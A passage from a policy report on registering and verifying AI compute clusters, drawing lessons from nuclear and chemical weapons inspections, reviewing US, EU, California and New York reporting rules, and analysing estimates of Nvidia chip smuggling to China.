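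This method tests whether a declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, but not whether it is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from it. A secret plant that uses secretly obtained uranium adds nothing to B, X, Y or E, so the accounts of the declared plants still balance. Completeness is similar to coverage, except that the gap lies within one filer's declaration. A government can file on time every year and pass every inspection without declaring its most important building.

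Iraq accepted safeguards in 1972, and inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found it there. During the 1980s Iraq also built a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for weapons, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. The IAEA could legally request special inspections at undeclared places, but it had never done so to look for a hidden programme, and it had little information on where to look.

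The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they went in with satellite images and an account from an Iraqi defector. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while trucks drove off with enrichment equipment, which the inspectors photographed. In September inspectors found a large collection of documents and refused to give them back, so Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

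After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began preparing to use its declared fuel for a bomb, hoping to finish before inspectors could react. The war interrupted the work, and the IAEA later accounted for the fuel. The declaration was correct whenever inspectors checked it, but Iraq had planned to make it false between visits.

### Adding samples, access and outside information

North Korea was an early test of methods that went beyond checking the accounts. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths, and laboratory analysis of the dust indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over a number of years. American satellite images also pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused,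 and a month later it announced that it was leaving the treaty. In 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Verification had exposed the false declaration, but nobody could force the government to correct it, so r was the weak term in this case.

The IAEA's members approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, factories that make certain equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material. It also reports its exports of listed equipment, and the agency can ask the receiving state to confirm them. The export reports give the agency a second record to check declarations against, similar to those that help tax authorities, because a hidden enrichment plant needs parts that another state may have reported exporting.

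Inspectors can also visit more places and take environmental samples there, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The protocol does not let them routinely check everything in the wider declaration. They use the access mainly to confirm that a site has no undeclared material, or to resolve a question or inconsistency, so they still need some reason for suspicion to visit a place elsewhere.

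Environmental sampling works because handling uranium leaves particles that are almost impossible to clean away completely. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, which a laboratory can measure in a single particle. If a state has declared only natural uranium at a workshop and a particle from its wall is far more enriched, the discrepancy needs explaining. The test depends on the declaration, because without it inspectors would have nothing to compare the particle with. AI training leaves no comparable residue in a data centre, so inspectors of computing work would need some other trace.

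South Korea is the clearest case of the protocol's influence on what a state declares. Its protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in the early 1980s, both in quantities far too small for a weapon. Inspectors had already asked about some of this work, so the protocol was probably not the only reason for the admission. But the case fits the reasoning behind the formula, that filers have more reason to declare an activity if they think others may discover it.

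Iran's programme came to light in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group publicised two nuclear sites that the government had not declared. Iran argued that under its agreement it did not yet have to declare the larger one, an enrichment plant, because no nuclear material had entered it. A duty that begins only when a plant is almost ready gives inspectors little time, and a duty to report an AI cluster could have the same defect if it began with the first training run. In 2003 inspectors asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed, and remodelled the building before letting them in. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested enrichment machines there with nuclear material. Some of the particles found in Iran had arrived on second-hand foreign equipment, so a positive sample can be serious evidence of undeclared work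 without proving it.

Western governments got their lead on Libya's nuclear weapons programme by watching a smuggling network that supplied it. In October 2003 they stopped a ship carrying enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States, and it gave up the programme that December. Inspections under its existing agreement had not found the programme.

Intelligence can mislead as well. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments argued that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons work. In March of that year, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of this and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. Investigations after the invasion supported the inspectors. Most of the cases above required outside information, but this one required inspectors to test that information.

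### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines two registers. Member states declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories they have, as well as civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. Companies report to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Declared weapons are then destroyed under supervision. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

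Industrial plants get a lighter check. In a normal recent year, the OPCW has carried out roughly 240 industry inspections, with several thousand plants open to inspection. Inspectors usually give a few days' notice, then compare what they see with the plant's declaration. They often find mistakes to correct, but no routine visit to a commercial plant is publicly known to have uncovered a secret weapons programme. Those plants may have had none, or anyone hiding a programme may avoid sites where inspectors are expected. The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing states report about trade in some listed chemicals. The figures frequently disagree, often because countries count or round differently, so a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating.

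The convention has a much stronger instrument for undeclared sites, the challenge inspection. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one. A government that did so would be publicly accusing another member, might have to reveal how it got its information, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. In practice this power has added little to u, although it may have deterred some states.

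Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had carried the last of the declared stock out of the country for destruction. The declaration led to this removal even though it was incomplete.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to examine what Syria might have omitted from its chemical weapons declaration. The team interviewed officials, compared documents and took samples, some of which contained traces of warfare agents or related chemicals that Syria had not declared at those places. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times, adding sites and activities, and gave explanations that the team often found inadequate. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

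The Syrian government fell that December, and the new authorities invited the inspectors back. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the old programme, several times the number that Syria had declared, though many may prove irrelevant. Inspectors also learned more about Libya's weapons after its government changed. Libya declared a stockpile in 2004, and in 2011 a new government revealed chemical munitions that the old one had hidden.

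### How far the comparisons apply to companies

Only a handful of governments are publicly known to have left serious weapons work out of their declarations. That is too few to calculate how often inspections succeed, and a government that hid its work successfully would not be among them. Crises also drove most of the reforms. The Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol, and the attacks in Paris and Brussels pushed the EU to revise its rules. Inspectors gained new powers, money, political support and better laboratories at about the same time, so it is impossible to say what sampling alone, for example, would have achieved without a crisis.

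International inspectors deal with states, which makes their work easier in some ways and harder in others than that of a national authority registering AI clusters. The IAEA and the OPCW know every government that might owe them a declaration, while a national authority may not know that a company exists, or may see only the shell company that bought the chips. But a national authority can obtain search warrants, demand bank and electricity records, and prosecute managers who lie, which international inspectors can't do. North Korea could turn inspectors away and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas a company remains subject to the criminal law of the country where its machines are. It can, however, put the machines in another country, just as some European buyers of restricted chemicals bought them across the border.

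## Reporting duties that now apply to AI developers and data centres

The United States came close to registering AI clusters, then dropped the idea. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would describe the training, their security measures and their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second would report its location and computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the cluster duty applied only to machines with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, which excludes most ordinary server halls.

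An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so reaching the threshold would have taken roughly 100,000 of them. At full speed, they would complete a 10^26-operation training run in less than twelve days. But Nvidia rates the same chip at twice that speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the number needed. The order did not specify a precision, so two owners of identical clusters could have disagreed about whether they had to file.

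The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry and makes wilful refusal a crime. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it each quarter if they had crossed either threshold or expected to within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer written questions. The department expected no more than 15 companies to file. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

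*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as proof that governments can administer compute reporting. That seems generous, because the department ran a pilot survey but regular filing never began, so there is no coverage rate or error rate to judge it by. The better argument for the design is that it would have had few filers. A small office could have read 15 reports a quarter in full, whereas the DEA expected 25,101 pill press forms a year.

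### Europe registers models

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the threshold. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", though the company can argue otherwise. The company must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and document the computing power, time and energy used in training. Officials can request these documents.

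The company does not need permission to proceed, but the Commission has powers beyond registration. It can classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, so a developer does not escape the duties by failing to file. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it still depends on developers to report the compute figure.

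A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for leading models doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that only a few models cross when lawmakers choose it will soon cover many more. The Act lets the Commission adjust the number but provides no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues, whom the paper cites, would raise it to 10^26. A higher threshold would leave officials fewer filings to read, but it would miss models that achieve more with less training compute.

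Outsiders can partly check how complete the reporting is. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it has classified as systemic risks, and anyone could compare this list with Epoch AI's estimates. Those estimates put 33 disclosed models above 10^25 operations by about mid-2025. A model that its developer never announced would probably be missing from both. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use there would generally have nothing to notify.

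### California and New York regulate developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that California does not require developers to file a statement identifying themselves.

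New York requires a filing under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, published on the New York State Senate's site as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Unlike a licensing law, the section gives the state no power to refuse a statement because it dislikes the developer or the model. A company that has filed and paid its share of the office's costs can continue its work.

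The statement must contain:

- every name under which the developer does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- its owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a privately held company, now or in the past five years, or 50% or more of a publicly traded one
- three people whom officials can contact

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The clause lets the office ask for more, but the law itself does not require the developer to name its models, reveal where its chips are, or state how much compute it used, even though the 10^26 threshold decides who has to file. The public report that accompanies a new model must include such things as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but it need not include the compute figure either.

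The first version of New York's law defined large developers by compute. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 changed the test to revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue does not have to file a statement, however large its training runs. Accredited universities doing academic research are exempt, as is Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that shares a supercomputer. Companies that only host other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A data-centre owner could therefore supply all the chips for a covered training run without having to file anything with New York.

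The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster. The state can now seek up to $1 million in court for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failure to file the disclosure statement counts as a violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Separately, the oversight office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. A full year of these charges comes to $365,000, or 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file. The European maximum for a company of about that size is €15 million.

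The new office that will receive the statements made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that a spokesperson would not say what the state would do to companies that failed to register. A week later the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at the state university in Binghamton will help review developers' safety frameworks.

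New York's first statements are due on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance rate yet. It will probably be close to 100%, because only a handful of companies qualify and they are well known in the industry. In the formula at the start of this report, c would be high, and so would u, since officials would notice at once if OpenAI had not registered. But a, the chance that a filing exposes a violation, would be almost zero, because a list of addresses and shareholders can't reveal an undeclared training run. Pill press registration had a different problem, because the people who mattered most did not file. The New York form requires almost no information that the state could not find on the companies' websites.

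New York's other duties require more. Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened, or of having good reason to believe that it did. These reports could reveal a danger, but they depend on developers assessing their own models honestly. A large developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, though it would then probably be breaching its duty to follow its published framework.

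Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, adds independent audits of compliance. A proposed second version of New York's law would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Data centres as users of energy and water

Governments have gone further in registering buildings, although for environmental reasons. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators to report every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, whether or not it does any AI work. Each year, operators report the site's size, electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, and some measures of its servers and data traffic, either to a national platform or directly to a European database. Reports for 2023 were due by 15 September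 2024, and the deadline since then has been 15 May, according to the European Data Centre Association's guide, *Energy Efficiency Directive*.

In June 2026, US Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, which would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report the centres' environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports without confidential business information. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), an operator that failed to report would first get a chance to correct this, and the agency could impose a penalty once the report was six months late. The bill doesn't set the size of the penalty or provide money for the work. A 2024 Senate bill would have made reporting voluntary. Like the pill press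 bills, H.R. 9183 will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first, though its sponsors will then be in the majority. California also adopted laws on data centres' energy and water in September 2026.

The 50-megawatt threshold is high in AI terms. At the rate given earlier, 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100 chips, a site just below the threshold could hold at most about 40,000. These could in principle perform 10^26 operations in about a month, enough to bring the developer under the New York law while the building stayed off the federal list. The European threshold is a hundred times lower. A 500-kilowatt site could hold at most about 400 H100s, which would need more than nine months at full speed to reach 10^25 operations. Any single EU site that could use these chips to train a model above the AI Act's threshold in less than nine months must therefore already report to the energy register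 every year.

### Following one cluster through the rules

The table compares the main duties.

| Rule | Who files, and when | What the filing contains | Who receives it | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Developers training above 10^26 operations; owners of clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Training, security and tests; location and capacity of clusters | Commerce Department | Criminal, for wilful refusal |
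| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports; published frameworks and model reports | Office of Emergency Services, and the public | Up to $1 million per violation |
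| New York disclosure statement (from January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | State oversight office | $1,000 a day, and up to $3 million in court |
| EU energy register | Operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Energy, water, heat, servers | National or European database | Left to member states |
| Barragán–Beyer bill (not law) | Operators of AI sites above 50 megawatts | Environmental impact | Environmental Protection Agency | No amount set |

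Suppose a property company builds a data centre in New York State with 100,000 H100 chips and rents them all to a developer, which trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the 2023 order, the owner would have reported the data centre's address and capacity, and the developer would have reported the training run. Officials could have compared the two reports, as the IRS compares a worker's tax return with the employer's wage report.

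The data centre's owner currently files nothing under the AI laws because it has trained no model. From January 2027, the developer will have to give New York its own address if its revenue is high enough. If it releases the model in Europe, it must tell the European Commission that training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can ask for the training documents, but the basic notice does not have to identify the data centre. If the data centre were in Finland, the owner would also report how much electricity and water it used, but not who rented the chips or what they trained.

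So none of the four regimes in force or about to take effect registers AI clusters as such. American export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips or use them remotely from abroad, but they do not produce a list of clusters in the United States. Of these rules, only the revoked order required owners to declare a cluster because of its computing capacity.

### How many data centres answered

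The European energy register is the only one of these regimes with published response figures. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants wrote, counted 770 data centres that had reported in the first round and estimated that the EU had 2,199, a response rate of 35%. The rate was 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries contributed no usable reports. Excluding Germany, which had passed its own law with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, the EU rate was 25%.

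The 35% is not a true coverage rate. Only 608 of the 770 sites were recorded as larger than 500 kilowatts, and some of the others had no duty to file. The estimate of 2,199 also includes an unknown number of small sites, since it came mostly from a commercial directory that data centres join voluntarily, with additions from industry associations. If all 2,199 were above the threshold, coverage would be 28%. If only half were, it would be 55%. The consultants could not narrow this range because no country could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory. The EU had not compiled a list of the data centres that had to file before it created the duty.

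The consultants offer mostly mundane explanations for the missing sites. The scheme was new, and operators had technical trouble uploading many sites at once. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to build a system to collect it. Some sites may have filed after the cut-off. The consultants asked associations and authorities in countries with few or no reports to help fill the gaps, and received one reply.

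A different explanation matters more for compute. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The operator may not know what the servers are doing, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it does know. If an AI law put the reporting duty on the building's owner, the owner could truthfully leave the most important fields blank for the same reasons.

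Accuracy was a problem too. The consultants judged that 76.8% of the filers had given plausible figures, but plausible figures can still be wrong. One of their tests divides a site's yearly energy use by its installed power to get the number of hours it would have had to run at full load. On this test, 183 sites had unreliable figures, typically because the result was below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The averages also suggest errors. Dividing average IT energy use by average IT power gives only about 905 hours, while the medians give about 4,180. A few very large errors in the power figures would explain the difference, perhaps from operators who entered watts instead of kilowatts.

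Checking this kind of arithmetic doesn't require inspectors, and the consultants were preparing automatic warnings that would appear while an operator filled in the form. DHS made a similar fix to its chemical questionnaire nine years after it started collecting answers. But the software can't detect a false number that is consistent with the others. The consultants also suspected that the register's measure of server capacity was too vague to capture the performance of servers built around graphics chips, which are the ones used to train AI.

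Data centre operators have had little reason to fear the consequences of not reporting. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, said in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of none. The second round of reporting, in 2025, also went badly. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the round, and that data published by the Netherlands, the most open member state, showed persistent quality problems.

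### The argument over light reporting

The low response in Europe can support either side of the argument about how much to ask. A defender of New York's approach could point out that the European form was long, required figures that many operators did not have, and relied on 27 governments to collect it. A statement of names and addresses should take a large company less than a day, and Hochul signed the first version of the law little more than a year before the first filings were due. The office can add questions later by regulation. In the meantime, it will have three people to call if a developer's model causes an emergency. Wiley also notes that the state's law is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal approach, and a short form gives companies less to object to.

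Secrecy is the more serious reason for asking for little information. A list with the location and capacity of every large AI cluster would be useful to a spy, a saboteur or a competitor. Data-centre operators already guard much less sensitive facts. The news organisation Investigate Europe reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) that lobbying by Microsoft and by the trade association DigitalEurope, to which Google, Meta and Amazon belong, led to a clause that keeps each site's energy and water figures from the public. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* also lists confidentiality as a notable difficulty with the reporting rules. Filers who don't trust an authority to protect their data may answer vaguely or not at all, which lowers both coverage and accuracy.

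But this is an argument for keeping filings confidential, which governments can do while still asking the questions. New York's law, once in force, will let developers submit their quarterly risk summaries in confidence. The 2023 order would have given cluster locations to the Commerce Department but not to the public. Answering is also cheap compared with the price of a cluster. The owner knows the type, number and address of the chips from the purchase records, and 100,000 chips cost billions of dollars.

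When the list of sites that have filed is confidential, journalists and researchers can't identify the missing ones, so the authority has to search for them itself. European authorities have so far been unable even to count the missing sites. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to remove the secrecy clause, which they called unlawful. A compromise would be to publish the names of those who have filed and keep their technical answers secret. New York will do something similar, since it must publish a list of registered developers.

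Speed is the weakest part of the case, because a light first version does not necessarily lead to a heavier one. New York's law became lighter before it took effect. Europe, by contrast, is moving towards heavier rules. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed rating data centres above 500 kilowatts on their resource use, and it is now consulting on minimum standards, which it plans to propose in the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027.

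If the ratings rely on the register, they will give it a purpose but may also reduce its coverage. Operators will want a label for an efficient data centre but will have a new reason not to report an inefficient one. To prevent this, officials would have to find the operators that don't report and make the consequences worse than those of a bad rating.

Adding a question about the number and type of AI chips on each site could turn the European register into a register of AI clusters with little new law. The register already covers small enough buildings for this purpose, and operators already have accounts in the database. The duty to report would also have to cover tenants who install their own machines, since they are the ones who know which chips they use, and somebody would still have to check the answers against the chip sellers' records.

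## Observations of diverted chips and of data centres

Officials can check a register of AI clusters against chip sellers' records only while the chips stay where the sellers sent them. American export controls forbid anyone to send the most advanced chips to China without a licence, but smugglers have taken large numbers there. These controls are much stricter than a duty to report, so the smuggling shows how determined buyers respond when a rule requires more of them than filling in a form. It also gives some idea of how often outsiders notice AI hardware that its owners want to hide.

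### Two ways of counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed published estimate, estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100 equivalent rates a chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about 2.5.) The middle figure would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

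Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways, one of which starts with diverted chips. The researchers listed twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, totalling about 282,000 H100 equivalents. They reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The result was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

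The scaling up affects the estimate most, and it rests on a guess. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities had found about a quarter of the diverted computing power, after looking at detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the 90% range for this share as 10–80% in one place and 10–60% in another. The estimate of 530,000 implies that the known cases came to about 130,000 after the reductions. The same cases would give an estimate of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, and about 217,000 at 60%.

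The other method starts with the black market inside China, where reporters had counted sellers and asked about their deals. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, which it put at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, which ranged from about 200 to 12,000. It then added a share for buyers who used no middleman. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

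The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it looks, because both are based partly on the same chips and news reports. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range, as it acknowledges. The narrower range is justified if the errors in the two results are independent, but it is too narrow if reporters missed the same kind of smuggler in both.

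The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100 equivalents were diverted through 2025. These estimates and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its model of sellers on the CNAS method.

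### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, the Justice Department charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers through a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but specifies only $510 million worth that did. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of them went there. In another case, against a company called Hao Global, a plea deal supports a figure of 1,776 H100s, but that is about one eightieth of the computing power in the Supermicro allegations.

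According to the indictment, the front company had no room to store or use the servers it was buying. A visit to its premises or a look at its electricity contract would probably have exposed it. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company, but the allegations became public only much later, in the indictment. Other investigations may be under way now, which is one reason lists of public cases lag behind the smuggling itself.

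The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the total. Nuclear inspectors compare records with stocks of uranium in the same way. Some of the uncounted chips may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

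Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about chip smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", his first public admission of something he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he learned in 2024 that the United States was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. When Nvidia later visited Megaspeed, it got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", and it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Huang also told the senators he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

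The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since it was against Nvidia's interest, but it doesn't narrow the estimates. The Megaspeed case is more informative about verification. Nvidia knew how many chips it had supplied and could visit the buildings, which is more than any authority could do under a registration-only regime. It still ended up with only a suspicion, and it risked losing billions of dollars in sales if it pursued the matter. A public inspector with the same sales records would have had no such conflict of interest and would have had the power to demand entry.

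Even an on-site inspection may not check for diversion. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but its purpose was to check that the machines had been installed properly. Epoch AI counts 2,400 chips from that broker among the alleged diversions.

### Records at the Chinese end

Selling these chips is legal in China, so buyers and importers there have less reason to keep them out of the records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate. This assumes that every server held AI chips. Countries also value and classify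 goods differently, as chemical weapons inspectors find when they compare trade figures, but it is hard to explain a sixfold gap that way.

Searching for individual chips produces far smaller numbers. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university procurement records. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in documents.

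The main figures rest on very different foundations:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China's server imports from Malaysia, 2024–25 | $3.8 billion | Chinese trade records |
| Malaysia's matching exports | $0.6 billion | Malaysian trade records |
| Megaspeed chips that Nvidia did not see | About 50,000 | Import records minus Nvidia's count |
| Computing power in public cases | 282,000 H100 equivalents | Allegations, mostly untested in court |
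| All smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | A model with an assumed detection rate |

None of these figures shows where the chips are now. Many sellers in China handled dozens of chips at a time, while other sellers and brokers told reporters of orders for hundreds or thousands. The smuggling data do not show whether buyers have since combined the chips into large clusters.

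### What happened when the rules tightened

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and widened the controls a year later. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, smugglers moved 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds, and the rest of the growth came from a shift to faster models.

In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. Over the next three months, smugglers sold $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI estimates that these chips were equivalent to about 44,000 H100s.

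If the lawful H20s arrived over four or five quarters, they averaged 44,000 to 55,000 H100 equivalents a quarter. The black market would have supplied nearly as much raw computing power in three months as the lawful trade had in an average quarter. Some of those sales would have happened without the new rule, since smuggling was already under way. The comparison also slightly overstates the smuggled chips' contribution, because the H20 runs trained models better than its arithmetic speed suggests. The black market still responded quickly, and its response resembles that of the methamphetamine market, where imports made up for most of the lost domestic production.

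Lawful shipments also increased. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million the year before that, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. A worldwide American licensing rule was about to take effect, so buyers had a reason to stock up, and Malaysia was building its own data centres. Export totals cannot show how much of the increase came from stockpiling, data-centre construction or smuggling.

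Officials have loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved sales of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). If smuggling turns out to have fallen in 2026, it will be hard to tell whether prosecutions or looser rules caused the drop.

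### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can avoid smuggling by using chips in another country. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Epoch AI leaves such use out of its totals because American rules generally permitted it when Epoch wrote in April 2026.

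The developer had previously rented the same Malaysian servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that when Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data-centre company asked its client to register in Malaysia instead. A register of tenants would have shown a Singaporean company leaving and a Malaysian one arriving, although the user and the servers stayed the same. A register must record who ultimately owns each tenant to show that the user has not changed.

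According to Quartz (2026), the US Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2026 that chip sales to any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever the company is, as they have since 2023. But the guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance did not define this term.

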